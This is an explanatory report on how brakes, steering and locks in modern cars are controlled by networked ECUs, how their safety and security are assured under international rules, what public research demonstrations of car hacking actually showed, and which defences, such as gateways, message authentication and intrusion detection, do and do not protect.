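# Assuring vehicle brakes, steering, automated driving and locks against deliberate attack

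## How do computers brake, steer and lock a car, and what does it mean to assure them?

Small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) control most functions of a modern road vehicle, including the brakes, steering and door locks. Each ECU reads sensors, runs software and drives actuators, which are the motors, pumps and valves that move things. A vehicle has between 30 and 150 ECUs, according to *Automotive Cybersecurity* (Lautenbach, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The first ECUs appeared more than forty years ago and had little or no connection to anything outside the car. They began to replace mechanical controls in the 1990s. In the early 2000s, when the first research papers on vehicle security came out, most vehicles still had no protection against malicious manipulation.

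Assurance means justifying a claim that such a system is safe enough to use. For brakes, steering and locks, that claim must now hold under deliberate attack, as well as when parts wear out or the weather is bad.

### From the pedal to the wheel

In an ordinary car with hydraulic brakes, the driver's foot pushes a piston, a booster multiplies the force, and fluid carries the pressure through pipes to the wheels, where it clamps pads onto discs. None of this needs a computer. But the pipes also run through a block of valves with an electric pump and its own ECU. The ECU reads the speed of each wheel many times a second and releases pressure at any wheel that is about to lock, which is called anti-lock braking. It can also run the pump to build up pressure the driver didn't ask for.

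Automatic emergency braking depends on that last ability. A radar and a camera behind the windscreen feed a second ECU. When this ECU calculates that the car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead, it sends a message over the car's internal network requesting a certain deceleration. The brake ECU checks that the value is plausible and converts it into pump and valve commands, and the car slows although the pedal has not moved. Because the brake ECU has no view of the road, safety depends on the value in the message being right and coming from where it should.

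The message usually travels over a controller area network (CAN), a pair of wires shared by many ECUs, together with a format for the messages on it. Each message starts with an identifier that marks what kind of data follows and how urgent it is. Every ECU on the wires receives every message and picks out the ones it needs. The basic format has no field that proves who sent a message. CAN is old and slow, with a maximum of 1 megabit per second in its classic form, but Lautenbach finds it is still the most used network for safety-critical functions because it is cheap and predictable. Faster alternatives include FlexRay and a version of Ethernet adapted for cars, while LIN is a cheaper one for things like windows and seats. Lautenbach judges that surprisingly few of these networks include security measures of their own, so carmakers have to add protection.

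A steering request takes a similar route. In most cars a steel column still joins the steering wheel to the front wheels. A sensor on the column measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and an ECU sets how much help an electric motor adds. A lane-keeping function uses the same motor. The camera's ECU sends a request over the network, and the steering ECU converts it into motor torque. Designers normally limit that torque so that a driver can hold the wheel against it.

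By-wire systems remove the physical link between the driver's controls and the brakes or wheels. A sensor measures the movement of the pedal or steering wheel, and an ECU reads it and sends electric signals to the actuators. Steer-by-wire has no working steering column, so a small motor at the steering wheel imitates the feel of the road. Electronic parking brakes have worked by wire for years, and main brakes are moving in the same direction. Some main brakes still use fluid to press the pads, while others use an electric motor at each wheel and no fluid. Early by-wire cars kept a mechanical backup, but newer designs drop it and rely on duplicate sensors, computers, power supplies and motors.

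If the electronics fail, a driver with assisted hydraulic brakes can still brake, though the pedal may need a much harder push. With full brake-by-wire, a second electronic channel must take over at once. This duplication works well against faults that affect one channel at a time, but less well against an attacker, because two channels that run the same software share the same flaws. An attacker can also use an assisted system's pump to brake the car or its motor to turn the wheel, although the driver keeps a physical link to the brakes and steering.

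To unlock a car, the driver presses a button on the key, which sends a coded radio message. A receiver in the car passes the message to the ECU for body functions, which checks the code. The ECU then sends a command to the door, often over LIN, and a motor moves the latch. A request from a phone app can take a different route to the same ECU, going first to the manufacturer's server, which may be in another country, and then over the mobile network to a modem in the car.

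Besides the modem, a car has other links to the outside: Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, the key receiver, a diagnostic socket that mechanics plug into, and sometimes a radio for talking to other vehicles and roadside equipment. A gateway, an ECU between the internal networks, passes some messages and blocks others. It should let the unlock request through to the doors and stop the entertainment system from sending anything to the brakes. Lautenbach notes that most attacks researchers have demonstrated first compromised an outer component, then went through it to reach the inner ones. Many new designs combine dozens of ECUs into a few powerful computers, so software has to enforce some of the separation that separate boxes used to provide.

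### Who has to act when something goes wrong

Two cars with the same cameras, brake pump and steering motor can fall into different legal classes, depending on who must step in when the system cannot handle a situation.

UNECE, the UN body that hosts international vehicle rules, covers driver assistance in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation applies to systems that steer and control speed together for long stretches while a human supervises. The driver remains responsible throughout and can override the system at any time with the pedals or the steering wheel. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, or eyes on the road, or both. If they are not, it must warn the driver, and if the driver does not respond, it must bring itself to a complete stop.

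The safety argument therefore depends partly on the driver, who is rather unreliable. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that people tend to supervise such a system less closely the better it works, and that monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but not mental distraction. An engineer who assumes the driver will correct a sudden false braking command is relying on someone who may need a second or two to notice it.

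An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is active, but only on the roads, in the weather and at the times of day it was designed for. Only an ADS may let the driver stop paying attention. Some ADS features still need a person ready to take over on request, while others need nobody. If that person does not respond, UN rules adopted in June 2026 require the vehicle to bring itself into a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

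That term means the stable state, usually a stop, that an ADS must reach when it cannot continue safely. Older texts use "minimal risk condition" for much the same thing. Under proposed UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, the car should stop fully with the parking brake on, and perhaps the hazard lights too. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next motorway exit or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what it can still do.

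None of those places is safe by definition. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) spells out the assumption behind the idea, which is that less motion means less risk. That assumption is doubtful for a car standing in a live motorway lane at night. Kröger and Brettin (2026) similarly point out in *Automated vehicles* that the condition is only the least risky state available in the circumstances. They collected nearly 30 reasons why an ADS might have to stop, from flash ice and fog banks to software errors and a lost radio connection. Malicious attack appears once in the list, as a possible cause of failure in a traffic management system.

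It probably deserves fuller discussion because of what must happen after the car stops. Under the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, the car may leave its stopped state only after a self-check, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. That is reasonable if the cause was fog. If the cause was an intruder in the car's software, a self-check run by that same software is weak evidence that the intruder is gone, and the operator may be looking at data that passed through that software.

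### Three reasons to brake for nothing

Suppose a car on a clear motorway brakes hard with nothing in front of it. There are three quite different explanations.

A system may malfunction because water has got into a connector and corrupted the radar's signal, or because a programming mistake has turned a small number into a large one. Functional safety means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions, and its main standard is ISO 26262. The usual defences are spare channels, self-tests, and checks of one sensor against another.

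Alternatively, every part worked, but the system misjudged the situation. The radar correctly detected a steel sign gantry above the road, but the software classified it as a stationary lorry. A workshop would find no fault in this car. Engineers call the field that deals with such errors the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, and its standard is ISO 21448. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) calls roughly the same idea "operational safety". Its definition covers false and missed detections, disturbances such as fog, rain and sunlight, and foreseeable misuse or error by people in or around the vehicle.

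The third explanation is that an intruder on the car's internal network made it brake by sending the brake ECU a message in the format it accepts, which the ECU then carried out. The sensors and the judgement were both fine. This case falls under cyber security, for which the standard is ISO/SAE 21434. Lautenbach distinguishes safety from security by their fault models. Both aim to protect people, but safety engineering mainly guards against random faults and security engineering against intentional manipulation. The two kinds of risk are hard to compare because engineers can measure how often a connector fails but have no comparable rate for an adversary.

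All three events look the same to the driver behind, and they can also have the same cause. A programming mistake that very rarely crashes an ECU is a functional safety problem, and if an outsider can trigger the crash at will, it is also a security vulnerability.

The categories fit worst when someone deliberately arranges what the sensors pick up. Suppose someone places an object or image by the road so that the camera software mistakes it for a pedestrian, and the car brakes. The camera's ECU sent the request, nobody altered it on the way, the software is exactly what the manufacturer installed, and the gateway blocked everything it should have blocked. Security checks of this sort establish where a message came from and whether anyone changed it. The request passes them because the attacker altered only the scene in front of the camera.

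This seems to fit under SOTIF because the mechanism is misjudgement, but much SOTIF reasoning concerns how often a confusing scene occurs in normal traffic. If a gantry of a certain shape fools the radar once in ten million kilometres, that may be tolerable. Someone who can build the confusing scene can make it occur whenever and wherever they like, so that rate no longer applies. The European Commission's definition does not name deliberate deception. One could stretch "misuse" by other road users to include it, but it is unclear whether an approval authority would read it that way. Unless a manufacturer explicitly assigns the problem to somebody, the security team can regard it as a perception problem while the perception team regards it as an attack.

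### What assurance consists of

Assurance starts with a claim precise enough to check. "The brakes are safe" is too vague. Under the European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, risk is unreasonable if its overall level, for occupants and other road users, is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This test works tolerably well for breakdowns and misjudgements, where crash statistics exist. It helps much less with attacks, because every car of a model may carry the same flaw, which can cause no harm for years and then affect many vehicles at once.

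The claim then needs evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to it. Engineers call this combination a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. For unwanted braking, the evidence might include tests in which engineers deliberately disable a sensor, thousands of simulated approaches to gantries and bridges, and an attempt by hired specialists to get a braking message past the gateway. One kind of evidence cannot replace another. For example, a million kilometres of driving without incident is almost no evidence of whether an intruder could have stopped the car along the way.

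Regulators have moved towards this kind of argument because they cannot test everything. Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the draft ADS rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The drawback is that a lot now depends on the quality of the documents and on who wrote them. A carmaker may buy a complete braking system from one supplier, which buys some of its ECUs from a second, which buys software or chips from a third. Lautenbach points out that each company may have only a partial view of the system, and that confidentiality can keep them from sharing what they know.

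For that reason, someone other than the manufacturer has to check its work. The newly adopted UN rules require audited safety management systems (UN News, 2026). How much checking happens before sale depends on the country. Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle design against set rules and must approve it before the vehicle can be sold. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the rules, and the authority investigates afterwards if it has cause.

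The last part is monitoring after sale. Cars stay on the road for 10 to 20 years and people keep finding new vulnerabilities, so a safety case that was sound at approval can go out of date even if the car has not changed. UNECE's rules for driver assistance define a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that happens while the system is switched on and either injures someone badly enough to need medical attention or sets off an airbag or similar protection. An intrusion into the brake network that causes no crash does not meet that definition, so detecting it takes a different kind of record. UN R155, the separate UN regulation on vehicle cyber security, requires manufacturers to be able to detect attacks and to keep log data for analysing them.

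## Has anyone taken control of a car's brakes or steering?

Researchers have done so several times since 2010, in test cars or with a driver who had agreed to take part. There is no confirmed public case of anyone doing it to hurt people. The demonstrations differ widely in how much access the researchers needed beforehand and how fast the car was going, and short accounts tend to omit both.

### Demonstrations from 2010 to 2025

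In 2010 a team from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) plugged a laptop into a car's diagnostic socket, which US law requires under the dashboard. Scientific American later described how this let them disable the brakes, brake single wheels and stop the engine, whatever the driver did. In one test, on a runway, colleagues in a second car switched off the brakes over a wireless link to the laptop while the first car was doing about 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). The pedal felt firm and the driver pressed it hard, but the car did not brake.

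An ordinary electronic failure would have been less severe, because it leaves the driver's hydraulic brakes working. An attacker who controls a running ECU can use its valves to keep brake pressure from reaching the wheels.

UCSD, which now identifies the car as a Chevrolet Impala, correctly describes the demonstration as done from a distance, but someone first had to put a laptop in the car. The obvious objection is that a person who can do that could cut the brake pipes instead.

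In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and the rest of the team accepted that critics had "justifiably" called the need for physical access unrealistic, so they looked for ways in from outside. They found several, including mechanics' tools, the CD player, Bluetooth and the car's mobile phone link. Wireless entry let them control a car from far away, track it and listen to the people in it. The researchers contacted manufacturers directly but did not name the brand publicly, and there was no recall. General Motors, which makes the Impala, took about five years to close the remote route fully.

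In 2015, the American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee without physical access to it. They reached its infotainment system (the screen, radio and navigation) over the mobile network, and from there its internal network. They disabled the transmission while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving at about 70 miles per hour on a motorway. The accelerator stopped working and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. They later disabled the brakes at low speed in a car park, and they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. gHale (2026) writes in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* that Miller and Valasek took control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. That is accurate but incomplete, and a reader would picture something worse than what happened.

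Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the US to install a software fix (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). The mobile operator also blocked the route on its network, which protected cars whose owners ignored the recall. In 2016 Miller and Valasek returned to the Jeep with a laptop plugged in, got past the software checks that had limited them to steering in reverse in 2015, and turned the wheel at speed.

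Also in 2016, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese internet company Tencent, made a moving Tesla Model S brake from 12 miles away. According to Tesla, the attack worked only if someone was using the car's web browser while connected to a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot. The group filmed the drive with the car moving slowly, and could also fold a mirror and open the boot on the move. Tesla sent out a fix wirelessly within ten days of receiving the report. It also began to require a cryptographic signature on new ECU software, so that an intruder could no longer simply replace the existing software. Jeep owners, by contrast, had to install their update from a USB stick or visit a dealer.

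The most recent case is the Nissan Leaf. In 2025 PCAutomotive, a Hungarian testing firm now called PCA Cyber Security, showed that it could enter a second-generation Leaf through Bluetooth flaws in the infotainment system. An attacker had to be near the car to get in, but could then use the mobile network to keep control. The firm operated the doors, mirrors, wipers, lights and horn, and turned the steering wheel. According to reports at the time, the car was moving when the wheel turned, but most of them gave no speed. The firm had told Nissan about the flaws in 2023. Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures, so outsiders cannot judge them.

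In *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*, a BBC article in Portuguese (McManus, 2026), Tamás Pentz, the firm's head of intelligence, says that whether an intruder can get from the infotainment system to the steering depends on how well the carmaker has separated them. He says complete separation is impossible because functions such as the parking assistant need both the screen and control of the car. A gateway that blocked everything from the screen would also block a feature the customer paid for.

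None of these tests clearly combined remote entry, motorway speed and control of the brakes or steering. In the runway test, researchers controlled the brakes at a fair speed, but they needed the laptop. The Jeep on the motorway lost drive, but its brakes still worked. This gap shouldn't offer much reassurance, because researchers have good reasons not to try the full combination in traffic.

### How many known flaws reach the driving functions?

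Researchers chose the few cars they studied, so their findings cannot show how common such weaknesses are. Estimating that requires counting flaws across many vehicles, and the result depends heavily on what is counted.

The figure that drew most attention in autumn 2026 comes from a study of 413 flaws in automotive software from January 2022 to September 2024, by Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that the paper appeared in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September and that the university publicised it on 21 October. External applications, which include apps, websites and cloud services, account for 36.2% of the flaws. Chips and embedded software account for 23.5%, and telematics, the software that logs and transmits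 data about the car, for 14.8%.

Basu's team collected the 413 vulnerabilities from existing reports rather than finding them by testing cars. The University of Gothenburg, in *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*, calls them "reported" vulnerabilities, and Öz traces them to the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of flaws that others have already found and disclosed. The team selected the entries that concern vehicles, cross-checked them against other sources, and sorted them by type of software, severity and the stage of development at which the mistake arose. Some press coverage gave the impression that the researchers had broken into cars. For example, Руденко (2026), in *Программное обеспечение автомобилей имеет сотни уязвимостей* on the Ukrainian news site Focus, credited them with uncovering hundreds of holes in car systems.

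The team itself ran five scanning tools over 20 open-source projects and identified 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into their own. But Nordqvist notes that finding a vulnerable library in a project does not establish that any particular vehicle contains an exploitable version.

So the 413 flaws provide little information about brakes. About 45% are rated high severity, but a flaw that exposes customers' addresses can get a high rating even if it doesn't affect the car. Basu told Öz that the findings do not mean every flaw is remotely exploitable or gives access to driving controls, and that the research cannot establish what share of cars an attacker could get into.

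In an earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, Basu and Staron (2025) counted 1,663 flaws in the same database from 2018 to September 2024. Their yearly figures for ECUs add up to 59, about 3.5% of the total, and that category covers much more than brakes and steering. A category with few flaws can still be dangerous. The Jeep attack began in infotainment, which accounts for even fewer flaws, 36.

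The university says the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled compared with the previous decade, but this widely reported finding may overstate the change. Part of the increase may come from changes in who was reporting what. In the earlier count, Basu and Staron recorded 334 flaws in chips and embedded software in 2019, when many reports about Qualcomm chips came in, and only 22 in 2023. That drop alone would raise the share of every other category. The shift is probably still real, because flaws in external applications also rose in number, from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2022, before falling to 53 in 2023.

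Even the total number of flaws depends on judgement, because someone has to decide which database entries concern cars. A keyword search for "vehicle" also returns entries that use the word figuratively. For January 2022 to September 2024, the earlier paper's figures add up to about 530 flaws, and the later paper's to 413.

In *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) based their study on attacks that worked. They ran eight contests in China between January 2023 and April 2024. In each, teams had about 15 days to attack six cars without any technical documents. A team first worked on a car it had legitimate access to, then had to repeat the attack on another car of the same model without that access. This second step is useful because it rules out attacks that work only for the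 owner. The contests covered 48 cars from 19 manufacturers and produced 592 confirmed flaws. Researchers submitted another 57 separately, bringing the total to 649.

Wang and colleagues report that 38% of these flaws could lead to "control hijacking", which they define as unauthorised control of critical functions such as steering or braking, but that only ten (1.5%) could lead to a driving accident. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if more than a third of the flaws gave an attacker control of the brakes or steering, far more than ten should have been able to cause a crash.

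The paper's breakdown by place and type explains most of the discrepancy. Adding up every group that carries the control hijacking label gives 247 flaws, which is exactly the 38%:

| Where the flaw was | Confirmed flaws | Labelled "control hijacking" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infotainment system | 208 | 151 |
| Phone apps | 66 | 31 |
| Modem unit | 28 | 24 |
| Internal networks | 31 | 24 |
| Driver assistance, gateway and other ECUs | 46 | 17 |
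| Cloud services | 245 | 0 |
| Radio components, such as keys | 15 | 0 |
| Charging points | 10 | 0 |

Most of the 247 flaws are in the infotainment system. Another 31 are in phone apps, which typically unlock doors or switch on the heating and cannot steer. The total matches if every flaw of a given type in a given place has the same label, which suggests that the experts judged types of flaw rather than recording, case by case, whether a team had operated the brakes. The ten accident flaws seem to be five that allowed unauthorised software onto an ECU and five that involved false satellite positions, and the experts rated neither group above medium risk. Across the whole set, they rated 55% of flaws low risk and only nine critical.

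The share that reached brakes or steering is therefore unknown, but probably well below 38%. The 41 hijacking flaws in ECUs and internal networks, about 6% of the total, may be a better guide, though an attacker could also combine a flaw in the infotainment system with one deeper in the car's systems. Wang and colleagues caution that confidentiality agreements prevent them from naming the models, and that short contests with prize money are not much like a patient attack. They confirmed no flaws in sensors, but an attacker can deceive a sensor without breaking into the car.

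### Has it happened outside research?

Pentz told McManus that most vulnerabilities currently appear only in research and that there is no record of attacks of this kind, either because criminals lack the technical means or because the return is low. His firm sells security tests to carmakers and sometimes to worried owners. It benefits when people fear attacks, which makes its statement that it knows of none somewhat more credible. But its carmaker customers would dislike hearing publicly that attacks had happened, and the firm can't see what police or intelligence services may know.

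The claim is wrong about car hacking in general, and McManus gives counterexamples. In 2023 thieves stole a security researcher's car by accessing its electronics through the wiring behind a headlight, and in January 2026 an attack on Delta, a Russian maker of car alarms, left some owners unable to unlock or start their cars. The claim does hold up against the published evidence on brakes and steering. Öz reports that only 17 vehicle-related flaws from the Gothenburg study's period appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Attackers may not have used those 17 against cars, since the same chip or web component may also be in phones or servers.

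Wang and colleagues also presumably knew of no crash caused by an attacker, or they would have used it as their main example of what is at stake. One of the examples they chose is the pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber test car killed in 2018, but the car's system had failed to identify her correctly, and no attacker was involved. The other is a flaw in Kia's online services that researchers found in 2024. Wang and colleagues write that it allowed remote control of the vehicle. In fact, the researchers could locate a car, unlock it, sound its horn and start it, but could not reach the driving systems.

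For ordinary criminals, low reward seems the stronger of Pentz's two explanations. They can make money from a stolen car or a customer database, but disabling a stranger's brakes earns nothing unless it is part of an extortion scheme. The explanation is much weaker for a government, or for someone who wants to hurt a particular person. Governments might value the ability to stop many vehicles at once, a concern that a Norwegian operator's test of its buses has made more concrete. They might also keep such an ability unused for years.

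The evidence on difficulty is more mixed. About 95% of the contestants in Wang and colleagues' study had previously competed in national or company-level security competitions, and over 85% had more than three years' experience with connected cars. Few criminals have that background, but many of the flaws the contestants found were elementary, including 75 weak passwords. The headlight theft also shows that criminals can get tools for a car's internal electronics when there is something to sell. To attack the brakes, they would still need knowledge of a particular model, and a remote attack would also require a working way in from outside.

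Pentz does not mention a third possibility, that attacks happen and nobody recognises them. If a forged message made a car brake or swerve once, the crash might look like driver error or an electrical fault. An investigator would need a record of the messages on the car's internal network and a reason to check it. Many older cars predate the logging that UN R155 requires, and the regulation does not apply in every country. The absence of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that attacks are not happening than it would be for theft, where the owner notices that the car has gone. Poor detection is not evidence that attacks are happening, though, and it could plausibly hide only a few isolated cases, because a campaign against many cars of one model would be hard to miss.

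### What AI-found flaws may change

Both sets of figures end in 2024, before the surge of 2026, when AI tools found very large numbers of software flaws. Evidence about vehicles since then is thin and comes largely from companies that sell protection. According to PCA figures reported by SecurityBrief UK, vehicle flaws more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 and their severity also rose. McManus cites a survey from this year in which 83% of automotive software developers thought vehicles would likely be significant targets for intrusion within three years. The survey measured developers' concern and did not count attacks.

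If AI makes it easier to find a way in, it weakens Pentz's first explanation but not his second. Thieves and extortionists would probably benefit before anyone who wants to attack brakes. Manufacturers can use AI too, and Mike Hawes, who heads the British motor industry association, told McManus that they already use it to identify vulnerabilities and respond to them faster.

A flaw can remain in cars even after a fix exists. PCA discovered PerfektBlue, a set of flaws in Bluetooth software that several carmakers had built into their infotainment systems. The supplier released corrections to its customers in September 2024, and each carmaker then had to test them and deliver them to vehicles. After its 2026 figures, PCA advised companies to verify that patches are present as well as track published flaws. Wang and colleagues' contests suggest such checks are needed, because in cars tested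 in 2023 and 2024, teams found publicly known flaws for which fixes had existed since 2017.

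## What protects brakes and steering if an attacker is already inside the car's network?

Several layers of defence protect the brakes and steering, but none is enough alone. Most of the demonstrated attacks began in an outer component such as the infotainment system. To brake the car or turn the wheel from there, an intruder has to get a message past the gateway, get the brake or steering ECU to accept it, avoid detection, and cause a movement that the driver cannot correct in time. Engineers can add a defence at each step. These defences work fairly well against an intruder in the infotainment system who pretends to be the camera's ECU, but they are much weaker against one who controls the camera's ECU itself.

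### What the gateway lets through

A gateway passes a message from one internal network to another only if the message is on its list of permitted messages. It therefore drops a braking request from the infotainment side, whatever the request contains. A good gateway also checks how long a message is, how often it arrives and whether it makes sense in the car's current state, so it can block a mechanic's diagnostic command while the car is moving.

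This is useful because it needs no secrets and no changes to the brake ECU. But it doesn't stop an intruder on the same side of the gateway as the brakes, and it fails completely if an intruder takes over the gateway, which is a computer with software flaws.

Carmakers also cannot make the list as short as they would like, because parking assistance needs a connection to the steering from the touchscreen or the driver's phone. *UN Regulation No. 79* (R79, 2018), which sets international rules for steering equipment, limits such functions to 10 km/h. In a careful design, the gateway lets through only a "start parking" request, an ECU on the inner side works out the car's path, and the steering ECU refuses parking commands above that speed. An intruder on the touchscreen could then start a parking manoeuvre but could not make the car swerve on a motorway.

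The check's weak point is the speed value, which the steering ECU usually receives over the network. The check is therefore only as reliable as the protection on that message. Miller and Valasek bypassed checks of this general kind in their second Jeep test.

New wiring layouts make it harder to keep a car's systems separate. Older designs put infotainment, engine and chassis on separate networks. Many new ones save cable by connecting each device to the nearest computer. *CANsec*, a white paper from CAST, which sells chip designs, describes how this breaks up the old division by function. A door motor and a wheel sensor in the same corner of the car may then share a computer, with only software to keep them apart.

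### Proving who sent a message

Message authentication lets the brake ECU reject a message from an impostor. The usual method in cars is Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), defined in the *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common software standards.

The sending and receiving ECUs share a secret key. The sender uses it to compute a message authentication code from the data, a number that identifies the type of message, and a counter. Nobody can feasibly work out the code without the key. The sender attaches the code to the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. Because the counter rises with every message, an attacker cannot record a genuine braking request and reuse it later.

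The full code is 128 bits long, too big for a classic CAN message, which carries at most 8 bytes, or 64 bits. AUTOSAR's first profile therefore sends only 24 bits of the code and the last 8 bits of the counter, and the receiver keeps track of the rest of the counter. These still take up 4 of the 8 bytes. Adding them to a message with 4 bytes of data makes it take about 40% longer to transmit, and a message with more than 4 bytes of data has to be split in two. AUTOSAR's third profile, meant specifically for CAN, also uses 4 bytes, with 28 bits of code and 4 of counter.

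A blind guess at a 24-bit code succeeds about once in 16.8 million (2^24) tries. AUTOSAR notes that the US standards agency NIST considers 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing, and that anything shorter needs careful judgement by an expert. For a braking request, 24 bits is probably reasonable. An intruder sending 100 guesses a second would need about two days on average to get one accepted, and the next genuine message would normally replace it within a fraction of a second. The receiver would also reject millions of messages in that time, which should be easy to notice if the car counts them. A 24-bit code would be a poor choice for a single command with a lasting effect, such as putting an ECU into reprogramming mode. Such commands are rare, so they can use longer codes without slowing the network.

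The specification also includes an override that makes an ECU accept messages that fail the check. Carmakers may need this during development, but an assessor should ask for proof that it is off in cars on sale.

Repair is another practical obstacle. A replacement ECU needs the right keys before the other ECUs will accept its messages, so the carmaker has to give some workshops a way to install keys without giving it to everyone. Lautenbach lists five industrial criteria for judging authentication schemes on CAN: support for repair, cost, compatibility with existing parts, acceptable overhead and enough detail to implement the scheme.

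### When the genuine sender is the attacker

An authentication code proves that the sender has the key, and an intruder who takes over an ECU can use its key. The camera's ECU, for example, needs a key to request braking in real emergencies. If an intruder took it over, they could send a false braking request with a correct code and counter, which would pass the brake ECU's cryptographic checks.

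Many ECUs often share a key, because CAN delivers every message to every ECU on the network and the simplest arrangement is one key for the whole group that needs to read a certain message. But any ECU that can check a message with a shared key can also forge one. A dashboard computer that only displays the car's speed could send a false speed to the steering.

Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 150 papers on attacks and defences for CAN, regard these shared keys as a more basic problem than short messages or slow processors. One alternative is a separate key for each pair of ECUs, but the sender may then have to send the same message several times. Digital signatures would let receivers check messages without being able to forge them, but AUTOSAR points out that a signature cannot be shortened, so it won't fit in a classic CAN message, and Serag and colleagues consider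 such signatures too demanding for many ECUs to use in everyday message traffic. A more promising compromise is a central monitor that has a different key for each ECU, checks every message and interrupts forged ones before other ECUs can accept them. This stops the dashboard computer from sending messages that appear to come from the brakes, but it doesn't stop the camera's ECU from sending false data under its own identity.

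Serag and colleagues compared 14 types of attack and found that six would remain possible even on an ideal network, in which every message has one authorised sender, nobody else can read or block it, and the network can quickly expel a compromised ECU. One of the six is false data sent by a compromised ECU. They conclude that the only remedy for false data is to understand how the message relates to the rest of the vehicle, which means checking it against physics.

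### Signed software still has flaws

Keeping intruders from taking over ECUs at all is therefore better. With signed software, which Tesla has required since the 2016 attack on its Model S, an ECU installs only programs that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. Secure start-up repeats the check each time the ECU switches on. A small program fixed in the chip verifies the first piece of software before running it, that piece verifies the next, and so on.

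These measures stop an intruder from permanently replacing the brake ECU's software, but not from exploiting a flaw in the genuine software while it runs. Such an intruder works in the ECU's memory and leaves the stored program unchanged, so the signature is still valid. Restarting the ECU may remove the intruder but not the flaw. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the ECU must refuse to go back to it. Some defences monitor a program while it runs, but Serag and colleagues find that they often need extra computing power and special hardware, and that researchers have not evaluated many of them for CAN systems.

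Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025), in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, studied such flaws in systems-on-chip, which combine several processors and radio functions on one chip and run systems such as infotainment and driver assistance. Of 1,113 flaws reported since 2018, they kept the 180 for which they could still access the public source code. Two researchers independently read the code for each flaw and assigned it a cause.

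The most common cause, in 72 of the 180 cases, was that the programmer had not checked the size or length of something before using it. About 87% of the flaws were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else running on the same processor. If a design uses software to separate functions on one chip, a serious kernel flaw can remove that separation. Wi-Fi software had the most flaws, 42, or 23%, although the paper's summary gives its share as 37%.

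For several common types of flaw, most fixes took between one and four months. In Wi-Fi software and in the code that passes messages between processors, they took from a day to about a year. But Basu and colleagues stopped counting when developers published the corrected code, and a carmaker would still have had to test it and get it into cars. If a fix was already public before anyone reported the flaw, they counted only the days between writing the fix and publishing it, which could be one. So the figures probably understate how long cars were exposed, perhaps by a lot. They also provide little direct evidence about brake and steering ECUs, most of which run on simpler chips with private code that outsiders cannot inspect.

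### Noticing an intruder

Some intrusion detection systems learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when it changes. Timing is the easiest thing to watch. If the camera's ECU normally sends a certain message every 20 milliseconds and two arrive in that time, one is probably false. Other detectors measure the voltage on the wires, because each ECU's electronics produce slightly different signals. These differences shift with temperature and age, so the detector has to keep relearning them. Serag and colleagues warn that a patient attacker could use this relearning to gradually teach it a wrong profile.

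Timing and voltage checks can reveal a device impersonating an ECU, but they miss a false request that the genuine ECU sends at the usual moment. To catch it, a detector must compare the request's content with other evidence. If the camera reports an obstacle and the radar detects none, something is wrong, but the cause could be dirt on the camera rather than an attack. *Stateful Behavior Inference and Runtime Enforcement for Vehicle Network Security* describes a system that learns how a car should behave in particular situations, as a set of states and permitted steps between them, and then enforces that behaviour. Its developers tested it on a Toyota Prius and in a driving simulator. Serag and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved, because a detector would need a good model of the whole car.

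Most detectors must be extremely accurate before they can be allowed to act on their own. On a network carrying 2,000 messages a second, a detector that is wrong about one message in a million would raise a false alarm roughly every eight minutes. That is annoying if the detector only writes to a log, but if it deletes the messages it flags, it will eventually delete a genuine request for emergency braking. Expelling a suspicious ECU from the network has the same drawback. Serag and colleagues give the example of a compromised brake ECU that attacks the infotainment system, where switching off the ECU would protect the infotainment system but impair braking.

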